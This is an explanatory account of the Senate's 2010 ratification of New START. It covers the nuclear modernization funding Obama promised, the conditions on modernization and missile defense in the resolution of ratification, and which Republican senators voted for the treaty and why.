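The Pentagon's share of the promised money was larger than the NNSA's and had less to do with the bargaining. In May the administration had estimated that it would spend "well over $100 billion" on delivery systems over ten years, and in November it repeated its May figures because the Pentagon had not finished its next budget. So that autumn's negotiations added several billion dollars for warheads and the weapons complex but nothing, at least on paper, for missiles, submarines or bombers.

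The biggest new item was the submarine that would replace the Ohio class. The November update put this at $29.4 billion over the decade, of which $11.6 billion was for research and development and $17.8 billion for design and procurement. It also listed:

- $1.7 billion for a new bomber, but only through 2015
- about $800 million over five years to develop a new cruise missile
- about $26 million a year to study a replacement for the land-based missiles

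These come to about $32 billion. If all of it was part of the $100 billion, about two-thirds of the total was for maintaining and upgrading weapons the United States already had. The share may have been slightly higher, since General Chilton had said that the total left out the bomber and the cruise missile. It is not clear how his statement fits with the sums in the update.

Much of this work was under way before Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty. Research on the new submarine had started in fiscal 2010. The Ohio-class submarines were due to begin retiring in 2027 because of their age, even after the Navy had extended their service by a decade. The Pentagon was also partway through an overhaul of the land-based Minuteman III missile, which cost more than $7 billion over the 2000s and 2010s, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. The Congressional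 Budget Office noted in 2013 that nearly all of the delivery systems and warheads were approaching the end of their planned lives.

The bargaining may have had more effect on what the administration said it would build later. On November 12, Verma reported to Clinton that Kyl had asked for an explicit commitment to a new cruise missile. The update sent to the Senate five days later said that the Pentagon "intends to replace" the old one. That statement required almost no spending in 2010. The expensive years of the new missiles and bombers came after the period the estimates covered. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) has since estimated that operating and modernizing all US nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034.

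### Kyl and Corker disagree

Kyl and Corker had written their memo together, but on December 22 they gave the Senate different accounts of why the money was there.

Kyl thought modernization was necessary and "independent of the ratification of the treaty", though he granted that it mattered more as the number of warheads fell, because there would be fewer spares if one type failed. He noted that all 16 experts who testified on the treaty had spoken of the need to modernize, and that many had called it necessary with or without New START. He also quoted Thomas D'Agostino, the head of the NNSA, who had called the investment plans "essential, irrespective of whether or not the START treaty is ratified". Spencer Abraham, a former energy secretary, had written that the treaty and the funding were separate issues and should stay separate.

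Corker agreed that they were "two very different things", but said he had no doubt that without the treaty "we would not have the modernization commitments we have in hand today".

Each man's account suited his vote. Kyl was about to vote against the treaty, so crediting it with the largest increase in nuclear weapons funding in years would have been awkward. Corker, who was about to vote for it, represented the state where the UPF was going to be built. Kyl's account also fits badly with his conduct. In July he had threatened to keep New START from coming before the Senate "until I'm satisfied about some of these things", and he could hardly have expected the threat to work unless the treaty gave him leverage over the funding.

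The two statements can both be true. Kyl, D'Agostino and Abraham were talking about whether the work was necessary, while Corker was talking about whether anyone would have promised to pay for it. Governments often put off necessary repairs, and the U.S. government had been doing so since at least 2005. Thune made both points, saying that modernization had to happen with or without a treaty but that it "certainly became a condition in order to have a treaty".

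Gates is the best witness on this point, because he ran the Pentagon under both Bush and Obama. Republicans often quoted his warning that the country could not keep a credible deterrent with fewer weapons unless it either modernized or resumed nuclear testing. The speech was about two years old when Thune presented the remark as recent, so Gates had been making the case before Obama took office. In June 2010 Gates told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had spent four springs asking Congress for this money, and that this was "the first time I think I've got a fair shot" at getting it.

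Kyl entered that remark in the record as support for modernization. It also supports Corker, because Gates had believed in the need all along but had failed to get the money for most of those years. Reif blamed the Bush administration for not building any bipartisan agreement on the purpose of nuclear weapons, and thought this had led Congress to cut or restrict programs, above all the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The treaty is an obvious candidate for what had changed by 2010.

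Perhaps Obama would have asked for more money even without a treaty to ratify. His own officials had concluded in the Nuclear Posture Review that the country needed both the CMRR and the UPF, and the administration's policy was to combine arms reductions with better care of the remaining weapons.

### What the timing shows

The administration made its first large request two months before the signing of New START. By then Congress had passed section 1251 and the 41 senators had sent their letter, so anyone drafting that budget knew that a treaty was coming and that Republicans would ask about the weapons complex. The dates fit equally well with a concession made in advance and with a president carrying out his own policy.

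The administration attributed the $4.1 billion November increase to better knowledge of the stockpile and progress in designing the two buildings. The designs had gone from about 10 percent complete to about 45 percent, and the cost estimates had risen with them. But only $340 million of the increase was for those buildings, so their rising cost explains about a twelfth of it.

Better knowledge of the stockpile explains rather more. Kyl and Corker counted about $1 billion for warhead work. The Pentagon had decided to keep more W76 submarine warheads than the NNSA had planned for, which added a year of work. The NNSA also added about $400 million to start early on a new arming and fuzing system for the W88, another submarine warhead. Changes like these are routine from one year's budget to the next.

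The largest part, about $1.7 billion, was for other construction and for maintenance. Some of this would support the additional warhead work. But the NNSA already knew about the maintenance backlog in May, and officials could have asked for the money in the first plan if they had thought it urgent. This part of the increase looks most like a response to Kyl. The update also addressed a smaller concern of Kyl's. He had asked in Arizona about a $30 million shortfall for neutron generators, and the update contained $40 million for neutron generators and gas transfer systems, another warhead component, though the administration may already have planned to include that money.

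Other observers of the negotiations assumed the treaty and the money were connected. Five former Republican secretaries of state, among them Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, wrote in the Washington Post on December 2 that funding for the complex had "become part of the negotiations in the ratification process". Reif (2013), in *Fact Sheet*, described the whole ten-year plan as part of Obama's effort to win Republican support. Kyl and Corker had no Democratic arms treaty to hold up when Bush was president, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that they had not pressed for larger budgets then, even though Bush's requests were smaller. It also noted that Kyl had not raised such objections when the Senate considered the Moscow Treaty in 2003.

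Like Gates and Lugar, Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator, thought the money might depend on the treaty. In an article that Reif quoted, they argued that New START gave Democrats who disliked strategic weapons a reason to fund them, and Republicans who disliked arms control a reason to vote for it. They were arguing for ratification and had an interest in stressing the connection, but what happened before 2010 partly supports their view.

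### How much was due to the treaty?

The evidence is strongest for a price of a few billion dollars. The administration added $5.4 billion to $6.2 billion in November, which comes to $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion over ten years after subtracting $1.1 billion for pensions. That estimate is probably still too high, because some of the money paid for changes in the warhead programs that the NNSA would have had to make anyway.

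The $10 billion that the May plan added to the earlier baseline is much harder to attribute. Obama's advisers wanted some of it for their own reasons, but they also knew they would need Republican votes. No public document separates the two motives, and the officials themselves may not have been able to. Kerry's $15 billion is therefore a sensible upper limit for the treaty's effect on the NNSA's planned budget. Reaching $21 billion or $22 billion requires assuming that Congress would have let the complex keep shrinking in real terms for another ten years. That is possible, since it had done so for the previous five, but the condition of the buildings was getting harder to ignore. There is little sign that the treaty changed the $100 billion for delivery systems.

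These are estimates of what Obama agreed to request. The treaty's effect is clearest in what Corker called "commitments": the NNSA's exemption from the September spending freeze, the early look at the 2012 budget, and the written promises between Obama and the four appropriators. The treaty gave senators a deadline and a president who needed something from them, and Gates had had neither in the four springs he had asked for the money.

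## What did the resolution require on nuclear modernization?

Obama had made promises about nuclear spending in letters and budget plans, and the Senate wrote some of them into conditions 9, 11 and 13 and declaration 12 of the resolution of ratification. These provisions required the president to send reports and certify his intentions, but they did not require anyone to spend money.

| Provision | What the president had to do | What followed if the promise failed |
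|---|---|---|
| Condition 9, on funding | Report to Congress within 60 days if funding fell below the ten-year plan or costs rose above it | The report had to discuss whether to stay in the treaty |
| Condition 11, on delivery systems | Certify that he intended to modernize or replace bombers, land-based missiles and submarines | The treaty could not take effect without the certification, but there was no penalty for a later change of plan |
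| Condition 13, on the CMRR and UPF | Certify that he intended to speed up their design and then request full funding | The same as for condition 11 |
| Declaration 12, on delivery systems | Nothing | Nothing |

### The funding commitment

Condition 9 has the strongest language about money. It describes the United States as committed to providing the resources for its warheads and laboratories, "at a minimum at the levels set forth in the President's 10-year plan". This looks like a spending guarantee, especially because the resolution makes its conditions "binding upon the President".

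But the pledge opens with the words "It is the sense of the Senate that", which senators use to state an opinion without creating a duty. The pledge therefore has no more force than a declaration, even though it appears among the conditions. Condition 9 also doesn't oblige the president to request the amounts in the plan.

The Senate could have required the president to request the money, but it could not have guaranteed it, because the House also votes on spending. Corker told his colleagues that he could call the treaty the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010", according to the Congressional Record (2010). Unlike an act passed by both chambers, however, a resolution of ratification cannot authorize or appropriate funds.

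The binding part of condition 9 is a reporting requirement. The president must send a report if Congress appropriates less than the plan calls for or if the work needs more money than the plan estimated. He must explain how he proposes to make up the shortfall, which projects need more money, how the shortfall affects the safety and reliability of US nuclear forces, and "whether and why" remaining in the treaty is still in the national interest.

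Rising costs were likely to trigger a report even if Congress fully funded the plan. Biden had said the administration expected funding requirements to increase in future years, and Kyl agreed. The reporting requirement, read literally, also covers the Pentagon's part of the plan, so a cut to the new submarine could trigger a report too.

It is less clear what level of funding would count as a shortfall, because Condition 9 specifies neither a sum nor a version of the ten-year plan. Its wording is unchanged from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's September draft, *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*. At that time the only ten-year plan was the one from May. The administration raised its figures in November, and senators presumably meant those figures, since they were debating them.

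The president also writes the report himself. One who wanted to keep the treaty could simply answer that it still served the national interest.

Kyl had at first wanted something tougher. On December 20 he filed amendment 4892, which included an understanding that failure to fund the modernization plan "would constitute a basis for United States withdrawal" from New START (Congressional Record, 2010). This would have given any later president who wanted to leave a ready justification, though it would not have required withdrawal. Members of Congress who disliked the treaty could have created that justification by voting against the money. The United States would also have been telling Russia that it might withdraw because of its own budget votes, whatever Russia did.

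Kyl had dropped the understanding by the time he called up the amendment on December 22. Thune, who spoke in support that day, still described the understanding as part of the text.

### Delivery systems

Condition 11 also began as part of Kyl's December 20 draft, and the Senate accepted it as a separate amendment before considering the two buildings. It required the president to certify that he intended to "modernize or replace" a heavy bomber and its air-launched cruise missile, a land-based missile, and a submarine and its missiles, and to maintain the American rocket motor industry.

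This wording dealt with Kyl's earlier worries about the cruise missile and the land-based missile, since condition 11 lists both. However, the word "or" allowed a president to keep repairing the existing land-based missile without building a new one. The condition also sets no dates, costs or numbers of weapons.

Wyoming's senators, John Barrasso and Mike Enzi, wanted a commitment to a specific number of land-based missiles, some of which the Air Force bases in their state. In September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected, by voice vote, a Barrasso amendment that would have required the president to certify that he would deploy at least 450 of them. When the two senators tried to bring up an amendment on the Senate floor on December 22, Kerry objected, saying the administration had not yet made its decisions about the missiles and needed flexibility to do so.

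A promise of 450 missiles would have ruled out the 400-missile force the Pentagon chose in 2014. Enzi, who voted against the treaty, had asked for a guarantee of 450 silos, loaded or not, and the Pentagon kept 450 silos.

Declaration 12 deals with the same weapons. Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican who later voted against the treaty, proposed it in committee in September, and the members adopted it by voice vote. It describes the United States as committed to the "modernization and replacement" of its delivery systems, which is a firmer promise than "modernize or replace", but the declaration was not binding.

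### The argument over advance funding

Condition 13 is what remained of Kyl's amendment after two days of bargaining. It concerns the two planned buildings, the CMRR and the UPF. Here are the three versions of what the president had to certify that he intended to do:

| Version | Design of the buildings | Money once the design was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Filed December 20 | "accelerate" | "request full funding" |
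| Called up December 22 | "accelerate" | "request advanced funding, including on a multi-year basis" |
| Adopted December 22 | "accelerate to the extent possible" | "request full funding, including on a multi-year basis as appropriate" |

According to the Congressional Record, Kyl explained advance funding in the December 22 debate with a hypothetical building that would cost $4 billion and take four years to build. Congress would normally appropriate $1 billion a year, which would limit how much work the builders could do each year. If Congress instead set aside the full $4 billion at the start, the builders could work faster whenever they had the chance.

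Kyl suggested requesting about three years' worth of money, and only after the designs were finished, rather than the entire cost up front, as the Pentagon does for an aircraft carrier. Builders who could do 15 months of work in the first 12 would then be able to pay for it.

Kyl's main reason for seeking advance funding was the schedule. The November plan had delayed both buildings, and he said senators had heard in a closed session that the buildings were needed by 2020 to extend the life of some warheads, three or four years before they would be finished. Finishing sooner would also end the extra expense of running the old plants. Kyl feared that later Congresses would cut the program, and with advance funding the builders would already have had several years' money.

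Kyl said he had heard two objections, one of which was that the Department of Energy had never funded a project this way. He replied that the Manhattan Project had been funded this way, since its director, General Leslie Groves, had asked for the money and got it without having to explain what it was for. Kyl admitted that he was oversimplifying, and a secret wartime program is a poor model for a peacetime budget. The Pentagon's large construction contracts were a better precedent.

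The other objection was that members of the appropriations committees might spend the unused money on something else. Kyl thought this unlikely, because the same people would already have agreed to the advance funding. He pointed to the four appropriators' letter to Obama.

Kerry had objections of his own:

- New engineers would take so long to hire and train that the design work would be finished before they could help.
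- Rushing such complicated buildings could waste money and increase the risk of design mistakes.
- Spending billions on them in a short period could take money from life extension programs and the inspection of warheads.
- The Armed Services Committee should decide such matters, and they did not belong in a treaty resolution.
- The treaty would have to wait for another certification, about money that Congress might not provide.

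Kerry's best argument was the danger to other programs. Kyl estimated that each building would cost about $5 billion. Even if that were spread evenly over ten years, three years' funding for both buildings would come to about $3 billion, while the NNSA planned to spend only $8.4 billion on all its weapons work in 2014. Unless Congress raised that year's total, other programs would have had to shrink.

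Kerry's complaint about another certification was weaker. He said the amendment would "lock the President into doing something he cannot necessarily do", but it required the president only to state what he intended to request. Obama could do that whether or not Congress later agreed to pay.

Alexander argued that the amendment gave the president more options. He said it "takes a little nudge" for the government to try something it has never done. He noted that Kerry had already softened the text by adding "to the extent possible". Kerry suggested turning the condition into a declaration, but eventually accepted it as a condition with the weaker wording on money. The Senate adopted it without a roll call.

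Kyl himself said that "nothing in this amendment reduces the President's decisionmaking or flexibility," according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4892, as Further Modified* (2010). The president would still decide how and when to request the money.

The resolution doesn't define "full funding". The administration had already committed in its November plan to "fully fund" the construction of both buildings, so the condition mostly repeated an existing promise. It added a suggestion of multi-year funding, but the words "as appropriate" made that optional. The promise to request funding also applied only once the design was complete, so a president could delay the request by slowing the design. The condition did not prevent the administration from postponing the CMRR in 2012.

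### The missing annual update

On December 22 Kyl said he knew the administration had agreed to a condition requiring an annual update of the section 1251 plan. Thune also told the Senate that the amendment would require an annual update. The adopted resolution contains no such condition.

Kyl's December 20 draft would have required each update to describe what the administration had done to carry out the previous year's plan. The president would also have had to attach the written judgments of the directors of the weapons laboratories and factories "unchanged". If a director thought the budget was too small, Congress would have read that in the director's own words.

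The promise of an annual update was instead in Obama's December 20 letter to Alexander. The letter committed only Obama, whereas a condition in the resolution would also have applied to later presidents. The final resolution did not include the directors' written judgments.

The final resolution also omitted Kyl's draft declaration that the government should choose among "the full spectrum of life extension options" for each warhead, based on the best technical advice. Kyl had complained in the spring about the administration's restrictions on replacement parts, and the resolution did not change them.

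### The certifications of February 2011

Obama sent the Senate his certifications on February 2, 2011. The White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011) covers modernization in two short paragraphs and also addresses other subjects, such as missile defense. Both modernization paragraphs begin with "I intend to" and repeat the Senate's wording almost exactly, including "to the extent possible" and "as appropriate", without adding sums or dates.

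The treaty entered into force three days later, according to the Congressional Research Service. Until then, the two certifications had given the Senate leverage, because Obama could not bring the treaty into effect without them. Conditions 11 and 13 required nothing after that, so a successor with different modernization plans would not have to certify anything about them. The Senate asked for other assurances every year, such as a certification that the United States could still monitor Russia's compliance. The only continuing duty on modernization was the report under condition 9.

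## What assurances did senators obtain on missile defense?

Republican senators also wanted to be sure that New START would not limit American missile defense. In 2010 the United States had 30 long-range interceptors, missiles that destroy incoming warheads in flight, in silos in Alaska and California. Obama planned to deploy other interceptors in Europe in four phases, under the European Phased Adaptive Approach. The last phase, due in 2020, would help protect the United States itself against long-range missiles from the Middle East.

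The administration said these defenses were for use against countries with few missiles, such as Iran and North Korea. Russia objected anyway because it relies on having enough nuclear weapons left after an attack to strike back. A country with good enough defenses could hope to shoot down the remaining missiles, and it would need fewer interceptors to do so if Russia had fewer missiles to begin with.

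### The disputed texts

The treaty's preamble recognizes an "interrelationship" between strategic offensive and defensive arms, which will become more important as the two countries reduce their nuclear weapons. It adds that "current strategic defensive arms do not undermine the viability and effectiveness" of either side's offensive arms. The word "current" leaves open whether future defenses might do so.

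Article V(3) of the treaty prohibits both countries from putting interceptors in launchers built for long-range land-based or submarine missiles, and from putting those missiles in interceptor launchers. The ban exempts five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California that the United States had already converted.

Russia said in a separate statement on April 7, 2010, the day before the signing, that the treaty could be viable only if there was "no qualitative or quantitative build-up" in American missile defenses. In a narrower second sentence, it said it could treat a build-up as grounds for withdrawal if the build-up threatened its strategic nuclear forces. Article XIV allows either country to leave on three months' notice if, in its own judgment, "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

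Critics of the treaty tended to quote the first sentence, which covers almost any improvement in American missile defenses. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee relied on the second sentence in its report because it saw no chance that those defenses would threaten Russia's arsenal during the treaty's ten years.

### The critics' case

Kyl argued that the preamble and the Russian statement together gave Moscow powerful leverage over future American programs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senator Lugar on Amending New START's preamble* (2010). Even without a treaty ban on better interceptors, Russia could threaten to withdraw over a planned improvement, and a president who valued the treaty might delay or drop it. Russia could then cite the preamble as evidence that the United States had accepted the connection.

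McCain complained in a letter to the Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had first told senators that the treaty would not mention missile defense, and then that only the preamble would. Article V(3) contradicted both assurances. He granted that the article's limit on missile defense "may not be a meaningful one" but thought it "sets a troubling precedent". He also quoted the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, who had called the link to missile defense "legally binding".

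Five Republicans on the committee added that a later administration might find Article V(3) unacceptable even if Obama's did not. They suspected that Russia would seek further limits in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the U.S.-Russian body that would handle questions about carrying out the treaty. They also wanted to read the negotiating record. The administration refused to release it, though Clinton gave the committee a classified summary of the missile defense discussions.

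Condoleezza Rice, secretary of state under George W. Bush, had a similar worry about the preamble. A senator quoted her in the Congressional Record (2010) as advising the Senate to make absolutely clear that it was not restoring the Cold War link between offensive forces and missile defenses.

### The administration's reply

The military responded on Article V(3) that it had no use for the launchers. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told the committee that a new interceptor silo cost $20 million less than converting an old one and was easier to protect. Submarines were even less suitable because the interceptors were the wrong size, used different fuels, and would have had to be redesigned to survive an underwater launch.

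General Chilton thought a Trident nuclear missile was worth far more as a deterrent than a single interceptor in the same tube. He also warned that Russia might mistake an interceptor launched from a missile field for a nuclear attack.

Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, was not satisfied with the assurances. She argued that threats might change during the treaty's lifetime and that the United States needed the flexibility to convert launchers as well as build them (*SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Act of 1999*, 2010, a Congressional Record entry titled after an unrelated bill). But the treaty allowed as many new interceptor silos as Congress would pay for, and the Pentagon already planned to keep eight empty ones in Alaska, so Article V(3)'s ban on conversion seems unlikely to have mattered much.

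Administration officials said that New START's preamble and Russia's statement on missile defense were not binding. Clinton called the preamble "simply a statement of fact", and Henry Kissinger called it "a truism". Bush and Vladimir Putin had described offensive and defensive systems as "interrelated subjects" in 2001. Gates said the Russian statement was "totally outside the treaty".

The administration also argued that Russia's condition for withdrawal could not plausibly arise. American doctrine called for at least two interceptors for every incoming warhead, and Russia would probably have well over 1,000 warheads on its missiles. The United States would therefore need at least 2,000 long-range interceptors, but it had deployed only 30 in more than a decade. Russia would see the interceptors being built and could add warheads or decoys.

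O'Reilly had explained the European plan to officials in Moscow in October 2009. He told them that even the interceptors in the fourth phase would be too small to reach Russia's strategic missiles. Russia signed the treaty six months later, knowing about all four phases.

Russia's statement also had a precedent. When the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, it said that the treaty would be viable only while both countries observed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses. The United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002. Russia announced that year that it would not bring into force START II, a 1993 agreement on deeper cuts, but it kept carrying out START I until that treaty expired in 2009. Kyl therefore had some reason to take Russia's threats over missile defense seriously, although Russia had not always carried them out.

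In some respects, New START restricted missile defense less than START I had. O'Reilly's agency could use a target missile that START I had restricted because its first stage came from an old submarine missile. It could also launch long-range targets from aircraft and surface ships, which allowed more realistic tests.

Part of the dispute was about what missile defense was for. Gates said that neither Bush nor Obama had tried to build a defense against Russia's arsenal, and that doing so would be "enormously destabilizing" and "unbelievably expensive". Some of the committee's Republicans wanted to move away from mutual assured destruction, in which each country is deterred because the other could destroy it in retaliation. The treaty was a small problem for anyone who wanted defenses only against Iran and North Korea, but senators who hoped for a shield against Russia had more reason to worry,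 because Russia had said that such a build-up could end the treaty.

### Changing the treaty or the resolution

The most direct remedy was to delete the preamble's passage on missile defense. Barrasso proposed this in the Foreign Relations Committee in September 2010 and lost 13 to 6. According to the Council for a Livable World, Kerry objected that the deletion would require renegotiating the treaty.

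McCain tried again on the Senate floor on December 18. He lost 59 to 37, as AFP's *US Senate rejects bid to kill Russia treaty* (2010) reported. Thirty-seven votes would have been enough to block the treaty itself. AP's *GOP bid to change U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty fails* (2010) noted that the vote raised doubts about whether the treaty could pass.

Deleting the passage would have reopened the negotiations, as would any change to the treaty's text, even though the passage imposed no obligations. Russia could have refused the change or asked for something in return. Lavrov said on December 20 that any amendment to the treaty or its preamble would kill the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2010).

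Enzi rejected this argument. He said in the Congressional Record that "going back and forth on treaties is not new" and that both governments should be willing to do it. He was right that an amendment would not automatically end a treaty. But Lavrov had ruled out further talks, and American inspectors would have stayed out of Russia's missile bases while the two governments argued.

The Senate could use the resolution of ratification to tell Russia how the United States read the treaty's preamble, and Russia did not have to agree before the treaty took effect. McCain used the resolution this way in his next attempt, amendment 4904, which he proposed with Lieberman and Corker. It left the disputed passage in place but stated that the preamble had no legal force. The Senate accepted the amendment by unanimous consent on December 22.

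### The assurances

By then the administration and the Senate had produced assurances in several forms:

| Assurance | Main content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's letter of December 18 | He would support deploying all four phases in Europe | White House |
| Condition 5 | The president must certify that the treaty does not require sharing data from missile defense tests | Committee draft |
| Condition 14 | The president must certify, and tell Russia, that the United States will keep improving its defenses | Senate floor |
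| Understanding 1, parts A to C | The treaty sets no limits on deploying defenses beyond Article V(3), new limits need Senate consent, and Russia's statement is not binding | Committee draft |
| Understanding 1, part D | The preamble is not binding | Senate floor |
| Declarations 1 and 2 | The Senate opposes further limits on missile defense and supports better defenses | Committee draft |

Obama sent his letter to McConnell on the day of the vote on the preamble, and Alexander had the full text printed in the Congressional Record. Obama wrote that the treaty "places no limitations on the development or deployment of our missile defense programs". That was a slight overstatement, given Article V(3). He promised to continue those programs regardless of what Russia did, as long as he was president and Congress provided the money.

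He was more careful about the later phases in Europe. He promised to "take every action available to me" to support all four phases, but said that new technology or a change in the threat could alter their details or timing, which left him considerable room to change the plan.

Condition 14 turned much of Obama's letter into a formal certification. Lieberman told the Senate that the president would basically be certifying what he had already written, according to the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010). Obama also had to communicate the certification to Russia when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification. It covers all four phases of missile defense in Europe, the modernization of the interceptors in Alaska and California, and continued work on a different long-range interceptor as a "hedge". It states that improving these systems would not justify Russia's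 withdrawal from the treaty, but also that the United States "cannot circumscribe" Russia's right to leave.

Condition 5 deals with telemetry, the data that a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Under START I, the United States had to share this data from 17 launches connected with missile defense, mostly because the targets and other test vehicles used parts of older long-range missiles. New START requires much less. The two countries agree each year on how many launches to exchange data about, up to five, and each chooses which of its own launches to include.

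The committee thought Russia might still ask for data on interceptors, since the United States was unlikely to test new long-range nuclear missiles in the next decade. Condition 5 confirmed that the United States could refuse, but it did not bar a president from sharing the data voluntarily.

Understanding 1 addressed the fear that Russia might obtain new limits on missile defense through the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Under it, any further limit on deploying defenses, including one agreed in the commission, would be a treaty amendment requiring the Senate's consent. This mostly repeated Article XV, which allows the commission to make only changes that do not affect either country's substantive rights or duties.

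Declaration 1 states that further limits on missile defense would be contrary to the national interest and asks for briefings at least twice a year. Declaration 2 began as an amendment by Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican. Administration officials objected in committee to wording that would have had the United States "remain committed" to layered defenses. The version senators adopted says that the country "is and will remain free" to build defenses against missiles of all ranges, and that it is committed to improving its defenses while the treaty lasts.

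The committee rejected stronger proposals. It voted 12 to 7 against Risch's proposal to require certain missile defense activities. It also voted 14 to 5 against a declaration proposed by James Inhofe of Oklahoma, which called for defenses on both coasts by 2015 that could fire at a missile, check the result and fire again.

On the floor, the Senate also added a sentence on missile defense to the condition about tactical nuclear weapons. The addition required the president to certify that American policy was to exclude defensive systems from any talks with Russia on those weapons.

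### Russia's answer

Russian officials had described the treaty differently to different audiences. Lavrov called the link to missile defense binding, but his deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, reportedly told a Russian parliamentary committee in July 2010 that the treaty "has no such restrictions". Medvedev said in April that an American build-up would not automatically invalidate the treaty, though it would give Russia an argument for raising the issue. Late in the year Putin told an American television interviewer that Russia would take "appropriate actions" if the United States improved its defenses.

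McCain pointed out a weakness in his own amendment. The certification under condition 14 would go to the Russian government but not to the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament. He thought senators would object strongly if Russia withheld part of an agreement from them. But the Senate had published its resolution, so members of the Duma could read the certification's wording before they voted.

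The Russian parliament approved the treaty in January 2011 and set out its own interpretation in the ratification law. The law treats the preamble, including the passage on offensive and defensive arms, as important for understanding what the two governments intended. It also lists the deployment of missile defenses that could significantly weaken Russia's nuclear forces as a possible ground for withdrawal. The two countries therefore still disagreed about missile defense when the treaty entered into force.

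### What the assurances changed

The assurances did not change Russia's rights or duties. Article V(3) still applied, and Russia could still decide for itself when to withdraw. The statement that the preamble was not binding also had limited effect, because a preamble can help explain what a treaty's articles mean even if it creates no duties. The Russian parliament used it in much that way.

The assurances had their main legal effect inside the United States. Declaration 8 of the resolution reaffirms a rule that the Senate adopted in 1988 with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under that rule, the United States must interpret a treaty as the president and the Senate understood it when the Senate approved it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in its report that this understanding comes from the treaty, the resolution and the administration's authoritative statements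 to senators. A later president would need new Senate approval or an act of Congress to reinterpret New START as restricting missile defense.

These terms did not meet Kyl's main concern, that a president might hold back on missile defense to keep Russia in the treaty, which a president can do without claiming any legal duty. None of the terms required Obama to build anything, and they did not stop his administration from canceling the fourth phase of its missile defense plan for Europe in 2013. They did make it harder for a president to cite the treaty as a reason for holding back.

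The administration conceded little with these assurances, because it already intended to do most of what it promised. Months before Obama's letter, it had requested $9.9 billion for missile defense in fiscal 2011, nearly $700 million more than the year before. The sentence about tactical weapons may have been a larger concession. Russia would want something in return for cutting its larger stock, and limits on missile defense were an obvious request.

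Obama sent his letter to McConnell, who announced the next day that he would oppose the treaty, citing its "missile defense implications" as one reason, according to The Washington Times. McCain called amendment 4904 "very helpful" but said it did not resolve his concerns, because Russian leaders kept contradicting it in public. Of the ten senators who had signed on to the amendment by the time the Senate accepted it, only McCain voted against the treaty.

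## Who voted for the treaty, and did the concessions win their votes?

The Senate approved New START on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that all 56 Democrats and both independents voted yes, so supporters needed seven Republicans. They got 13 of the 39 who voted, six more than they needed.

According to the roll call in the Congressional Record, the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty were Lamar Alexander and Bob Corker of Tennessee, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe of Maine, Robert Bennett of Utah, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, Thad Cochran of Mississippi, Judd Gregg of New Hampshire, Johnny Isakson of Georgia, Mike Johanns of Nebraska, Richard Lugar of Indiana, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and George Voinovich of Ohio. The three absent senators, Christopher Bond, Sam Brownback and Jim Bunning,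 were also Republicans.

Kyl had obtained most of the concessions but voted no, as did 25 other Republicans. Obama's promises failed to win over the party, but they could still have decided the outcome by persuading a few senators.

### The last three weeks

Most Republican support came late. On December 2, two weeks after the administration sent its updated spending plan, 22 Republican senators wrote to McConnell that they had "numerous amendments requiring significant debate", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *22 GOP Senators say whoa on New START* (2010). When floor debate began in mid-December, Lugar and Snowe were among the few Republicans who had announced their support.

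On December 15 the Senate voted 66 to 32 to take up the treaty, with nine Republicans in favor. Alexander voted no because he thought senators should have more time for amendments and debate.

Six days later Alexander announced that he would vote for the treaty. He was part of the party leadership as chair of the Senate Republican Conference. Corker, Murkowski, Voinovich, Isakson and Bennett quickly followed, the Arms Control Association reported. The same day the Senate voted 67 to 28 for cloture, which ends debate and needs 60 votes. Truthout's *Obama Wins Senate's 67-28 START Vote, Ensures Ratification* counted 11 Republicans among the 67. Gregg and Johanns were not among them but voted for the treaty the next day.

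### The amendments and their authors

Every amendment to the treaty's text failed. The Senate also rejected some proposed additions to the resolution of ratification. One of these, a Kyl amendment on verification, lost 30 to 63, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00297*. It would have made the Senate's consent depend on new agreements with Russia about inspectors' access and about sharing telemetry from new missiles.

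Senators softened four amendments and then accepted them by voice vote. Two were Kyl's, one on delivery systems and the other on the CMRR and UPF. McCain, Lieberman and Corker wrote one on missile defense, and George LeMieux of Florida wrote one on tactical nuclear weapons. All four placed duties on the American president without requiring Russia's agreement, which made them easy for the administration to accept.

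The concessions did not win over most of the Republicans who wrote them. The main exception was Corker, who voted yes. Kyl, McCain and LeMieux all voted no, as did Jim DeMint and Jim Risch, who had added language on missile defense and delivery systems in committee. Some people had speculated that McCain would vote yes if his amendment passed, and bring three or four Republicans with him.

The amendments could still have reassured other senators. On December 22, Isakson thanked Kerry and Lugar for accepting changes on missile defense and modernization. He called these the "two contentious points" and said the changes left them fully "buttoned down".

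### What the supporters said about the money

Alexander tied his vote to the funding more firmly than most. On December 21 he said the treaty left enough warheads "to blow any attacker to kingdom come" and that Obama had committed $85 billion to making sure they worked. The next day he said in the Congressional Record that "under no circumstances" should the Senate ratify the treaty without the modernization plan. Cochran had joined him in the appropriators' letter supporting the treaty and the funding together.

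Corker said the "whole body of work", meaning the treaty and the commitments around it, made his decision very easy. But he also told the New York Times that the vote was "not even a close call", which suggests he might have settled for less. He and Isakson had already voted for the treaty in committee in September, when the administration had offered only the $80 billion plan from May. Their votes are therefore stronger evidence that the May plan won support than that the money Obama added in November did.

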